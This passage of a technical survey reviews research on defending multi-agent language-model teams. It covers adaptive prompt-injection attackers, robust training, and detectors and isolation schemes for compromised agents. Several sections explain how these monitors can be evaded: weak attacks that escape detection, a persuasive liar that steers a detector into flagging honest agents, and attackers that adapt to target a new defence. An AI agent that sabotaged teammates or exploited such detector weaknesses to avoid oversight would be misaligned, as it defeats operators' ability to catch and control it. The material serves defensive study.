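The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so fifteen rounds don't mark a limit on what these attackers could achieve.

Repetition alone could explain much of the rise, since an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each of fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time. To check this, Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, again with fifteen attempts. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers, and in none when they couldn't. In these scenarios, the attackers clearly gained from adapting.

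Attacks that worked against one model often failed against another. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from successful contests, the inputs succeeded again in 67.2% of trials against the same model but in only 11.8% against the other two models. A designer who tests a new system on attacks saved from an old one may therefore badly underestimate the danger.

The benchmark also shows that a defence can work against some attacks and not others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's prompt telling it to prefer the original task to later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successful attacks fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none. In a scenario about keeping a secret, they stayed at 18 out of 45.

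All of these defenders worked alone and had no tools, so the figures don't carry over directly to teams. A compromised teammate may also find it harder to experiment, because honest agents can remember its earlier messages. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57.4% to 31.5%.

Adding a defence can give attackers something new to attack. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents wrote and revised attacks and defences for simulated robots over eight generations. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attacking agents had begun to target the new defence itself. The evidence is thin, because the experiment ran only once on each of two platforms. But it illustrates a problem with the third premise, because the threat set cannot include attacks on a defence that does not yet exist.

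### Changes of task, timing and team size

The fourth premise can fail even if the attacker does nothing new. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unusual thoroughness. Its method leaves the language models unchanged and trains a small network to decide which agents may send messages to which others. In each round, the network scores every agent from its recent answers and those of its neighbours, drops the agents with low scores and links the rest. It is trained on whether the group's final answer is right, so it doesn't need labels showing which agents are compromised.

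In the main tests, six agents discuss a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and some turn hostile in the third or fourth. Fan and colleagues changed the conditions between training and testing. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, when most of the agents turn hostile. A "targeted" attacker argues for one specific wrong answer, and an "untargeted" attacker argues for any wrong answer.

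| What changed between training and testing | Same conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Team size, from four agents to six | 64.7% | 64.1% |
| Task, from another set of questions | 64.7% | 62.5–63.4% |
| Task, and timing from fixed to random | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Attack, from untargeted to targeted | 60.1% | 49.7% |
| Task, timing and attack | 60.1% | 56.9% |
| Task, timing, attack, and share of attackers from 40% to 70% | 60.1% | 45.1% |

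(The last three rows use Qwen3-8B, a weaker model than the GPT-4.1-nano of the others.)

Changing the team size or the task made little difference. The score was lowest when everything changed at once and the test became harder. Even then, the group scored far higher than two other methods, which scored 24.2% and 22.5% when trained and tested under the same conditions. The figures are probably noisy, since changing only the attack lowered the score more than changing the attack, task and timing together.

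How well robustness carried over depended heavily on which attack settings were used for training and which for testing. When Fan and colleagues trained on random timing and 40% attackers, then tested on fixed timing and 70% attackers, accuracy on MMLU was 66.0%. This suggests that designers should train on unpredictable timing even if they expect attacks at fixed times.

The attackers were simple prompted agents that knew nothing about the network scoring them and gave wrong answers as soon as they turned. Every agent was still honest in the first round, so the group could have avoided the attack by stopping there. A single GPT-4.1-nano agent answers 70.6% of the MMLU questions correctly, more than the group did with three or four attackers. TodyComm is good evidence of transfer between settings and between similar attacks, but it doesn't test an attacker that tries to keep its score high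 until the last round.

### Training for caution towards partners

Instead of collecting more attacks, designers can train agents to depend less on their partners in general. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each agent an imagined partner that tries to lower its reward but pays a penalty for straying from the real partner's behaviour. The agent values a plan x at

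min over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, q)]

Here q is the real partner's policy, p is the imagined partner's, U is the expected reward, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much p differs from q. The number τ sets how cautious the agent is. When τ is close to 0, the penalty for differing from q is so large that the imagined partner behaves like the real one. When τ is very large, there is almost no penalty and the agent plans for the worst case.

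The robot from an earlier section can go to a heavy crate, worth 10 if its teammate helps, or carry a parcel worth 3 by itself. If the teammate helps 90% of the time, the robot values the crate at about 8.4 when τ is 0.1, 4.5 when τ is 0.5 and 2.3 when τ is 1. In the last case, it chooses the parcel. A designer can therefore use τ to set a level of caution between full trust and the assumption that every teammate is hostile.

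Caution can improve cooperation as well as limit losses. In many shared tasks, one agent learns to leave the work to its partner, which goes badly when it meets a partner that has learned to do the same. A cautious agent doesn't count on its partner, so it does its share. Qu and colleagues prove that caution raises the shared reward in one simple class of games and limits free-riding in another.

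Qu and colleagues compared their training method, SRPO, with IPPO, a standard method that lacks the imagined partner. Agents trained with SRPO did better with new partners in a cooking game, tag and a card game, though in tag they scored slightly lower with the partners they had trained with. The researchers also trained small language models to debate school mathematics in pairs. When models of different sizes were paired for the first time, the share of problems that both got right rose in all six pairings, by between 1.7 and 13.7 percentage points. When the partner was weak and had not been trained this way, the trained agents' own accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 points.

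None of these partners was malicious. The penalty for straying also keeps the imagined partner fairly close to an honest one, so the agents never train against determined sabotage. The debate results suggest that the language models still relied heavily on their partners. The smallest SRPO model got 40.5% of problems right when paired with the weak partner, but when it was paired with the strongest model, both were right 87.3% of the time. It must have adopted many of the stronger model's answers, and a persuasive malicious agent could presumably exploit that reliance.

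### Cases of transfer

Robustness does sometimes carry over to attacks not used in training. Ju and colleagues trained debating agents to resist one insider, and the agents also resisted another. Teams using the Bayesian-game method resisted a range of attacks. Most of the other good examples come from single language models.

*CHASE* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender in alternation, then tests the defender on five attack methods kept out of training. The average score for harmful output, where lower is better, fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.272 after one cycle of training, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. The gains shrank with each cycle. The attacker got more prompts past the defender, but those prompts kept less of their original harmful purpose. *GPT-Red* likewise found that robustness to instructions hidden in an agent's input, measured on tests outside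 the training set, rose fairly steadily during training.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a harder test, running adaptive attacks directly on the finished defender. Three standard attack methods succeeded 45.0%, 48.8% and 61.6% of the time against the original model, and 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of the time against the defender after it was trained jointly with an attacker. The 25.3% rate came from the only method that doesn't write readable prompts, and the training had focused mainly on readable prompts. Robustness thus seems to have carried over least to the attack that was most unlike the training.

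These models mostly learned to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions, which are easier to recognise than a teammate's false report about a document. Their results are therefore weaker evidence that robustness would carry over to new attacks in teams that divide up their work.

### A convincing test

A test that supports claims about new attacks would have at least these three parts:

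1. It holds out whole families of attack. Rewording a familiar attack yields only fresh examples. If a team trained against one persuasive insider, the held-out families might be two insiders who collude and an agent that turns hostile late in the task. Designers must also keep these families out of any tuning, or they become part of the training threat set.
2. It retrains attackers against the final defence. The researchers freeze the finished team and train new attackers against it in every position, some starting from earlier attackers and some from scratch. They report the most successful attacker as well as the average, because a failed attacker may simply have got stuck.
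3. It states the attacker's budget. This includes the compute, the number of attempts and what the attacker can see. A curve of success against budget is more useful than a single figure. If it is still rising at the end, the last value is a lower bound on what a patient attacker could achieve.

A single extra round of adversarial training is not enough. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites hidden instructions until they get past a defence, points out that a detector trained on its attacks would just face a new search for ones that work, because the attacker can always adapt to the latest defence. Li and colleagues did train new attackers against every position in the frozen team when they tested the Bayesian-game method. None of the studies of language-model teams described so far did this.

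Researchers should also change the task, team size and timing together, because TodyComm's largest loss appeared only when changes were combined. They also need a comparison team whose settings were tuned just as carefully. Li, Mao and colleagues found that settings such as learning rates mattered more than the training algorithm in 9 of their 18 tasks. For methods already designed to be robust, better settings raised robustness by an average of 65.8%. A new defence may therefore look better than an old one only because its designers tuned it more carefully.

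A small number of trials can't rule out a low attack success rate. If an attacker fails in all 36 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To put the rate below 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 trials with no successes for each attack and each position they want to make a claim about.

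## Detecting a compromised agent

A team can also defend itself by identifying a compromised member. A detector may catch an attack that nobody anticipated if the attack changes something the detector measures.

A detector gives each agent a suspicion score and flags every agent whose score passes a threshold. Honest agents sometimes behave oddly and compromised ones often behave normally, so their scores overlap and any threshold misclassifies some agents. A lower threshold catches more compromised agents but also flags more honest ones.

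The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that an agent is compromised, given its score, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × (cost of missing a compromised agent) > (1 − p) × (cost of flagging an honest one)

If missing a saboteur does 50 times as much harm as a needless check, an agent is worth flagging once the probability p that it is compromised exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If flagging means shutting down an agent that the whole job depends on, a false alarm may do about as much harm as a missed saboteur, and p has to exceed about 50%.

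A detector's detection rate is the share of compromised agents it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest agents it flags. Many studies instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, an operator can't use it to determine how many false alarms to expect at a particular one.

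### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | What the detector compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected actions | an agent's actions with a prediction of them | records of normal runs and a view of the agent's actions |
| Conflicting evidence | an agent's report with other agents' reports on the same matter | agents with overlapping information |
| Message content | an agent's messages with its neighbours' messages or with known attacks | access to the messages and the topology |
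| Internal activations | the numbers inside the agent's model with those from normal runs | access to the running model |

It is easier to tell from conflicting evidence that something is wrong than to tell which agent is at fault. If one robot reports that an aisle is clear and another reports that it is blocked, at least one of them is wrong, but a third robot may have to check the aisle to determine which. The trimming and scoring rules described earlier use such conflicts to discard messages without identifying the agent at fault.

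### Predicting a teammate's actions

In a team trained by reinforcement learning, each agent's policy normally stays fixed after training, so its teammates can learn what to expect from it. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a detector that runs on every agent and needs no central monitor:

1. Each agent watches normal runs and trains a small neural network to predict each teammate's next action from its own observations so far.
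2. When a teammate acts, the agent computes the score log(p(a) / p(max)), where p(a) is the predicted probability of the action taken and p(max) is that of the likeliest action.
3. The agent averages the scores over a number of recent steps, or over the whole run.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, the agent flags that teammate.

Suppose the network gives three possible actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The most likely action scores 0 and the least likely scores log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. An honest agent takes the least likely action a tenth of the time, so a single low score is only weak evidence of compromise. Over many steps, an honest agent averages about −0.45, while a compromised agent that acts at random averages about −1.07. After 25 steps, a threshold of −0.75 on the average score would separate the two in most runs.

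Dividing by p(max) adjusts for the network's confidence. When all the actions are about equally likely, they all score close to 0, so the detector ignores choices it couldn't have predicted.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft battles, a food-gathering game and a game of tag, with teams of three to ten agents. The attacker either chose one agent's actions to do the most harm or distorted what that agent saw. The AUC was at least 0.96 in seven of the eight tests and 0.873 in the other, which used distorted observations in the food game. The detector's networks had trained only on normal runs, so both attacks were new to it.

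Detection was also fast when normal behaviour was predictable. In a battle with ten soldiers and up to 150 steps, the team caught these attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began partway through, detection took about 20 steps or fewer. In the game of tag, which lasts only 25 steps, detection took a larger share of the run because the agents' first moves are close to random even when none is compromised.

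These tests counted false alarms for one agent in each run. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each agent in a team of ten, and these errors are independent, nearly 10% of attack-free runs will include at least one false alarm.

#### Attackers that know the detector

Kazari and colleagues then trained attackers using information about how the detector worked and what thresholds it used. In most of the games, attackers that were harder to detect also did less harm, because they had to behave much like the honest agents they had replaced. This is the best argument for such detectors, since they can limit the harm done even by attackers they fail to detect.

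The exception was the food game, where the team detected one attacker only about 20% of the time, even though that attacker did as much harm as any in the study. Kazari and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Agents that see different parts of the world can't predict one another well, and when a task requires very precise coordination, a small departure from normal behaviour can do a lot of damage. Many useful teams have both features, because they divide the work and their members depend on each other's timing.

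They also prove an upper limit on the harm from any attack whose expected score stays above the threshold. Calculating the limit requires finding the best possible attack in a slightly easier version of the problem, and reinforcement learning can only approximate that attack. The result is therefore an estimate of the worst case, and a better attacker might exceed it.

#### Continuous actions

A robot's motor takes a number, such as a speed, rather than one of a few moves. To use the first detector, a designer would have to divide each number's range into intervals. With nine numbers per action and only three intervals for each, the network would need 3⁹ = 19,683 outputs.

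Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, needed only 54 outputs for the same nine numbers. Their network predicts a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a centre μ and a spread Σ. The score for an action a is

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

which measures how far the action lies from the prediction, relative to the usual spread. If the prediction is accurate and an action consists of d numbers, an honest agent's score averages −d/2 with variance d/2, whatever the situation. The detector can then watch for a departure from an average that it knows in advance.

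It does this with a running total called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". At each step, the detector updates the total c to

max(0, c + (−d/2 − z) / √(d/2) − w)

where w is a small allowance that lets ordinary variation drain away. Suppose d = 2 and w = 0.5, so an honest agent's scores average −1. If an agent scores −1, −3, −2.5 and −4 on successive steps, the total goes to 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 5. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags the agent on the fourth step. A second total tracks scores that are too high, because an agent that matches the prediction too closely is unusual as well.

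The table gives some results from three simulated tasks. The trained attacker learned to do the most harm, while the other attackers either acted at random or slightly shifted the agent's normal actions in a harmful direction.

| Task and attack | Team reward, no attack | Team reward, attacked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker, trained attacker | −12.7 | −107.6 | 0.996 |
| Multiwalker, small shifts | −12.7 | −42.7 | 0.674 |
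| World Comm, trained attacker | 37.6 | 26.7 | 0.995 |
| World Comm, random actions | 37.6 | 30.4 | 0.677 |
| Pistonball, trained attacker | 228.6 | 83.1 | 0.999 |
| Pistonball, small shifts | 228.6 | 215.1 | 0.581 |

Kazari and colleagues' detector is excellent at catching the most damaging attacks but unreliable against some weaker ones that still matter. Their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection is fair for Pistonball, but in World Comm, random actions did two-thirds as much harm as the trained attacker and were hard to detect. In Multiwalker, small shifts did nearly a third as much harm as the trained attacker, and the detector's AUC was similarly low.

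The bell curve also has to capture how the numbers in an action vary together. When the researchers treated them as unrelated, the AUC for detecting random actions in Multiwalker fell from 0.99 to 0.73. The numbers in a random action may each be ordinary but form a combination that no honest agent would choose.

In the worst case, ten agents that all watch one another need 90 prediction networks. The researchers reduced this to one network per watched agent, shared by all its observers, and detection was about as good. With two compromised agents, the method still achieved an AUC of at least 0.98, where a run counted as a success only if the team caught both.

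### Messages and the communication graph

Language-model agents act mainly by writing text, so there is no short list of actions to predict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, use the content of the messages together with the pattern of who sent them to whom. At the end of each round of discussion, their system does the following:

1. A standard text-embedding model converts each agent's messages into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
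2. A graph neural network adjusts each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. Its verdict on an agent therefore depends on what the agent read as well as what it wrote.
3. The network estimates the probability that each agent is under attack.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so their messages no longer reach the others.

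The network learns from labelled examples. The researchers ran groups of GPT-4o-mini agents in which they had told some members to spread misinformation, given them manipulated tools or put false records in their memories. They trained the network on the groups' conversations to tell these members from the rest. The prompt attacks used 800 combinations of questions and topologies.

The tests covered five models and four topologies (a chain, a tree, a star and random graphs). Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their measure attack success rate, but it is the share of agents that give a wrong or malicious response, so it also includes honest mistakes. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and topology, their results are:

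| Attack | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, links cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, common-sense questions | 26.5% | 51.3% | 29.9% |
| Misinformation, exam questions (MMLU) | 15.6% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| Misinformation, grade-school mathematics | 9.9% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Manipulated tools | 16.6% | 37.7% | 25.0% |
| Poisoned memory | 9.9% | 31.9% | 16.9% |

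(These averages come from the individual results. The paper gives an average reduction of 16.3 points for poisoned memory instead of 15.0, because of a misprinted entry.)

Cutting links stopped nearly all of the spread on the exam questions and most of it on the common-sense questions. Little spread occurred in grade-school mathematics, where agents can check the sums themselves. The defence had mixed results against tool attacks. In groups built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of agents behaving badly was higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies. In the star, for example, it was 25.0% with the defence and 16.7% without. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

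The detector worked well in larger groups. After training on groups of eight agents, it reduced the share of bad responses from 50.8% to 11.5% in a group of 65 and from 22.8% to 2.2% in a group of 80. It also worked with models and topologies it had not trained on. But these tests used the same kinds of attack as the training, so they provide little evidence of how well the detector would handle new kinds.

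Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that the detector identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy in groups whose members had different roles. Accuracy counts missed attackers and false alarms together, but an operator needs to know the rate of each. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker may already have misled other agents by the time the system identifies it.

### Detectors that need no labelled attackers

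Labelled examples of real attacks are scarce, and a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector only on conversations between honest agents. For each agent, the detector combines the vector of the agent's own message with the average vector for its neighbours and the average for the whole group.

The detector still needs abnormal examples to learn from, so the researchers create them by picking some agents at random and pushing each one's vector in a random direction, by a distance proportional to the vector's length. The network then learns to place honest agents close together and the altered ones far away. In use, an agent's suspicion score is the negative of its average similarity to all agents in the group, so the agent least like the others gets the highest score.

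An ordinary classifier trained on random artificial noise might learn to recognise only that noise, which, unlike an attacker's message, has no meaning. Miao and colleagues recognise this difference and instead chose a training method that compares agents with one another.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that a detector can miss a few harmful words in a long, ordinary reply if it represents the whole message as a single vector. Their detector, XG-Guard, also computes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). It averages all the agents' vectors to get the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each agent's message and its individual tokens lie from that theme.

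XG-Guard adds the two measures together after multiplying the token measure by their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rank agents the same way and negative when they disagree. A few striking words can distort the token-level theme so much that the honest agents look odd, and a negative weight corrects for that. XG-Guard is trained to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and not with the theme of a different one.

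The token scores also show an operator why the system flagged an agent. In one example, they highlighted the phrase "find the personal details". Sometimes they highlighted punctuation marks, so a person still has to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

Pan, Liu and colleagues compared all three detectors, mostly in groups built on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUC averaged over four topologies:

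| Attack | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, common-sense questions | 0.996 | 0.779 | 0.897 |
| Misinformation, exam questions | 0.990 | 0.832 | 0.932 |
| Misinformation, grade-school mathematics | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.978 |
| Manipulated tools | 0.994 | 0.858 | 0.992 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 0.992 | 0.813 | 0.992 |
| Poisoned memory, common-sense questions | 0.958 | 0.743 | 0.938 |

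BlindGuard and XG-Guard were trained without any of the attacks used to test them, so XG-Guard's results are good evidence that a detector can catch attacks that were not in its training data. The XG-Guard paper's claim of an AUC above 0.90 in every setting is slightly too strong, because the AUC was 0.871 and 0.898 in two of the 24 settings. G-Safeguard still did best overall, but it was trained on labelled attacks.

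The comparison leaves out the false alarm rate, because each detector flags the three agents with the highest scores. This is a reasonable way to compare rankings during an attack, but in a group with no attacker it would flag three honest agents every time.

#### Node evaluation

Another approach, node evaluation, judges an agent by its effect on the group's result. The name comes from treating each agent as a node in the communication graph. TodyComm, described earlier, uses a version of this approach, learning to score agents from whether the group's final answer is right.

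Node evaluation measures usefulness, so an agent with a low score may be honest but weak rather than compromised. An operator deciding whether to look for an intruder needs to know which it is, though the difference may not matter if the group only needs the right answer.

An operator could also measure an agent's influence directly by running the group again without it, but testing every member of a team of ten would take ten extra runs. The result can also mislead, because removing a compromised agent changes nothing once it has persuaded the others and they repeat its claim themselves.

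### Internal activations

An agent following an attacker's instructions can still write messages that look ordinary. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, a detector that examines the model's activations instead of its messages. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it writes. AcMAS takes them from the final layer at the end of each reply.

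AcMAS averages these vectors over a set of normal runs to get a typical pattern, μ. It then scores each new vector h by

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. AcMAS flags an agent when δ exceeds 0.12. When the group works in rounds, the detector also updates the typical pattern after each one, using the agents it has judged normal.

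This design doesn't need a communication graph, which helps when agents work at irregular times instead of in rounds. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard analyze all the messages from one round together, so without rounds they mix recent messages with old ones.

Xu and colleagues tested all three detectors on groups built on the open model gpt-oss-20b. The prompt attacks imitated the style of ordinary requests, so they were harder to recognise than those in the earlier studies. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the false alarm rate:

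| Attack and timing | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised prompts, in rounds | 82% / 20% | 63% / 30% | 95% / 4% |
| Disguised prompts, irregular | 55% / 45% | 42% / 52% | 94% / 5% |
| Manipulated tools, in rounds | 78% / 26% | 59% / 35% | 93% / 6% |
| Manipulated tools, irregular | 49% / 50% | 37% / 56% | 92% / 7% |
| Poisoned memory, in rounds | 81% / 22% | 62% / 32% | 95% / 4% |
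| Poisoned memory, irregular | 51% / 48% | 39% / 55% | 94% / 5% |

(The disguised prompts used common-sense questions, and the poisoned memories came from PoisonRAG.)

When agents acted at irregular times, G-Safeguard did little better than chance, and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than compromised ones. The graph-based detectors' results also varied widely between runs. Even when agents acted in rounds, G-Safeguard wrongly flagged a fifth of honest agents when tested on disguised prompts, despite an AUC of 0.943.

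AcMAS's checks add about 0.2% to the time a model takes to reply, and 50 normal runs are enough to build a good typical pattern. Its accuracy stayed above 97% with four open models and in groups of 8 to 80 agents.

The researchers set the threshold using a separate set of test cases, so a new deployment would need its own threshold. A threshold of 0.08 raised the false alarm rate to 12%, while one of 0.16 missed 15% of compromised agents. Detection also got worse when the agents moved to a new type of task, but recovered once the typical pattern included 50 to 100 normal runs from that task.

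AcMAS may partly be detecting unusual input, not just the corrupted reasoning that Xu and colleagues infer from unusual activations. An agent's final activations summarise everything it has read, including any text the attacker inserted. A detector of unusual input would still be useful, but it would probably also flag honest agents with odd but harmless instructions. Giving honest agents such instructions, as Peigné and colleagues did in their chemistry laboratory, would help to show what AcMAS detects.

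AcMAS also requires access to the running model, so an operator can't use it on agents that run on another company's servers. An attacker could also adapt to the detector. Xu and colleagues argue that gradually changing an agent's activations without triggering an alarm would be difficult, but they leave such attackers for future work.

### Why most alarms can be false

AcMAS's error rates look low, but an operator with similar error rates could still find that nearly every alarm is false. Suppose a team has ten agents, and one of them is compromised in 1% of runs. The detector catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Over 10,000 runs, the results are:

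| | Number of agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags, about 1.9%, are correct. A compromised agent is 19 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, so a flag is fairly strong evidence. But honest agents outnumber compromised ones by 999 to 1, so the odds that a flagged agent is compromised are only 19 to 999. If the errors are independent, about 40% of attack-free runs will include at least one false alarm.

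Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In Xu and colleagues' results, 93% to 96% of AcMAS's flags were right. Together with the detection and false alarm rates, those figures imply that about half of the scored agents were compromised. With the same error rates and one compromised agent in a thousand, only about 2% of the flags would be right. The rule of always flagging three agents would do even worse, since it would raise 30,000 flags in 10,000 runs and at most 100 of them could be right.

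The false alarm rate in this example would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 independent honest cases without a false alarm.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Suppose every flagged agent goes through another test with the same error rates. About 90 compromised agents and 250 honest ones would fail both, so 27% of the remaining flags would be right. After a third independent test, 87% would be right. Two detectors that read the same messages are likely to make the same mistakes. Checking the document that an agent claims to have read would be a better second check because it relies on different evidence.

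The share of correct flags also depends on how often attacks happen. If one agent in the team were compromised in 20% of runs, 28% of flags from a single test would be correct. An operator could therefore treat the same score as more serious when an agent has just read untrusted web pages than when it has worked only with internal files.

A flag that is right 1.9% of the time is still useful if the response causes little disruption. By the rule above, acting on it is worthwhile when missing a compromised agent would be more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a flag may well justify rereading a document, but it will rarely justify shutting an agent down.

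### The honest expert and the persuasive liar

BlindGuard and XG-Guard both assume that a compromised agent looks unusual next to the rest of the group, but an honest agent that knows more than the others looks unusual too. In the earlier trimming example, four agents guessed 10 and one expert had the correct figure, 30. Suppose a detector scores each agent by its average similarity to the whole group, including itself, and counts two answers as similar only if they match. The four agents who are wrong each score 0.8 and the expert scores 0.2, so a detector that flags the least similar agent will flag the expert.

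If a detector flags the agents whose answers are least similar to the group's, a persuasive liar can make it flag honest agents. In a group of five, the liar is easy to spot while it is the only one giving a false answer. Once it has persuaded two others, the three agents who share that answer have an average similarity of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the two who still disagree. The detector now ranks those two as the most suspicious, and cutting their links would isolate the only agents still giving the right answer. Checking early in the discussion helps, but an early check can't use evidence that appears later.

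A compromised agent can also do harm while rarely disagreeing with the group. Suppose a task involves ten questions, and a compromised agent agrees with the group on nine and lies about the one that matters. An expert who corrects the group on three questions agrees with it only 70% of the time, so the expert looks more suspicious than the compromised agent when agents are judged by how often they agree with the group.

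Evidence from trained insiders suggests that detecting a compromised agent is difficult in practice. In Ju and colleagues' debates, a monitor identified the insider in only 13.0% of cases and named an agent as the insider in 20.5% of debates that had none.

The other detectors avoid some of these mistakes. A detector trained on labelled attacks doesn't have to treat disagreement as suspicious if its training examples include honest agents who disagree and are right. AcMAS compares an agent with records of normal behaviour rather than with its current teammates, so an expert who disagrees with the group needn't look abnormal. Detectors that predict actions compare each agent with its own past behaviour, but they may flag an honest robot that swerves to avoid a hazard only it can see.

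A detector cannot determine from these signals whether a claim is true. That requires evidence about the claim itself, such as the source document, a reading from a second sensor or a repeated calculation. Checking this evidence takes time, so a group could use a detector to decide which claims to check first.

Most of the tests of language-model detectors used questions that every agent could attempt, so they included few honest experts. A more demanding test would give one honest agent a document that contradicts the group and count how often the detector flags that agent. It should also include a compromised agent that disagrees with the group just as often, so that the detector can't tell the two apart by disagreement alone.

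## Isolating a compromised agent and repairing the system

Once a detector has flagged an agent, the operator has to decide how much to limit that agent's influence. Limiting it too little lets an attacker continue, but limiting it too much wastes the work of honest agents, since most flags may be false. Removing the agent doesn't fully repair the system, because other agents may still rely on what it told them.

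### Forms of isolation

The table lists the forms of isolation, roughly from mildest to strongest:

| Measure | What changes | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a message's weight | other agents give its messages less weight | influence the group, but more slowly |
| Hold a message for checking | the message waits until someone has checked it | send anything that passes the check |
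| Cut a link | some or all agents stop receiving its messages | use its tools and any remaining links |
| Remove its vote | the group decides without counting it | persuade the agents that do vote |
| Revoke permissions | it loses access to tools, files or accounts | send messages and vote |
| Replace the agent | a clean copy takes over its role | nothing, but its earlier messages and records remain |

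The right measure depends on how the agent could do harm. Cutting its links to other agents, as G-Safeguard does, can stop it from persuading them to do harm, but if it can send money by itself, the operator also needs to revoke its access to payments. Replacing the agent works only if the new copy is clean and the operator has closed the entry point, which the attacker could otherwise use again.

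### Blacklisting the lowest-ranked agents

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, let each agent decide for itself which others to ignore, so the group doesn't depend on a central monitor. Each protected agent has a small scoring model that gives every message a credit score, R. Feng and Pan trained the model on debates that included attackers, using pairs of good and bad replies to the same question. Training lowers the average of

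−log σ(R(good) − R(bad))

where σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This pushes the good reply's score above the bad one's. A second term compares the good reply with a reference answer. It is meant to tie the scores to the facts, but as written it rewards scoring the good reply above the reference answer.

In each round of a debate, a protected agent does the following:

1. It scores every message, taking into account the question and a summary of the discussion so far.
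2. It ranks the senders and adds the k lowest to its blacklist.
3. It ignores everyone on the blacklist, in this round and all later ones.
4. It summarises the remaining messages and writes its own reply.

Each blacklist belongs to one agent, so a blacklisted agent can still talk to any agent that hasn't blacklisted it.

Feng and Pan tested groups of eight agents with three attackers on six sets of questions. The scoring model had trained on attacks that used persuasion, weaknesses in the topology and altered messages, but not on prompt injection, manipulation of the agents' reasoning biases, or misleading content generated in response to the debate. By the third round, the groups answered 90% to 94% of questions correctly under the familiar attacks and 83% to 88% under the new ones, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. Feng and Pan describe the new attacks as stronger, so it is unclear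 how much of the difference arose because the model hadn't trained on them.

In the paper's main comparison, SentinelNet classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of attackers, depending on the questions. This falls short of the near-perfect detection within two rounds claimed in the abstract, but is much better than G-Safeguard, which classified 68% to 73% of agents correctly in the same tests. Scoring the messages added about 5% to the running time.

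The blacklist rule has a serious weakness, because it always removes at least k agents, even from a group with no attacker. Feng and Pan don't state the value of k they used. Removal is also permanent, so one poor answer silences an agent for the rest of the debate.

SentinelNet has one advantage over detectors that look for agents unlike the rest. Its scoring model learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it could spare an honest expert who disagrees with the group. But the model has only 3 billion parameters, while the debating agents have 72 billion, so it may not recognise when an expert is right. Feng and Pan argue that attackers who imitate good answers, distort the debate gradually or collude would still fail, but they tested none of these attacks.

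### Checking a message before delivery

An agent lands on a blacklist only after it has sent something suspicious. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, point out that this may be too late, since isolating an agent that has leaked a password doesn't make the password secret again. SAIGuard instead estimates what a message would do to the group before delivering it:

1. It converts each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector.
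2. When a message arrives, SAIGuard holds it and adds its vector to the recipient's in a simulated copy of the group.
3. A graph neural network passes the effects along the links between agents. Each of its two layers stands for one round of communication.
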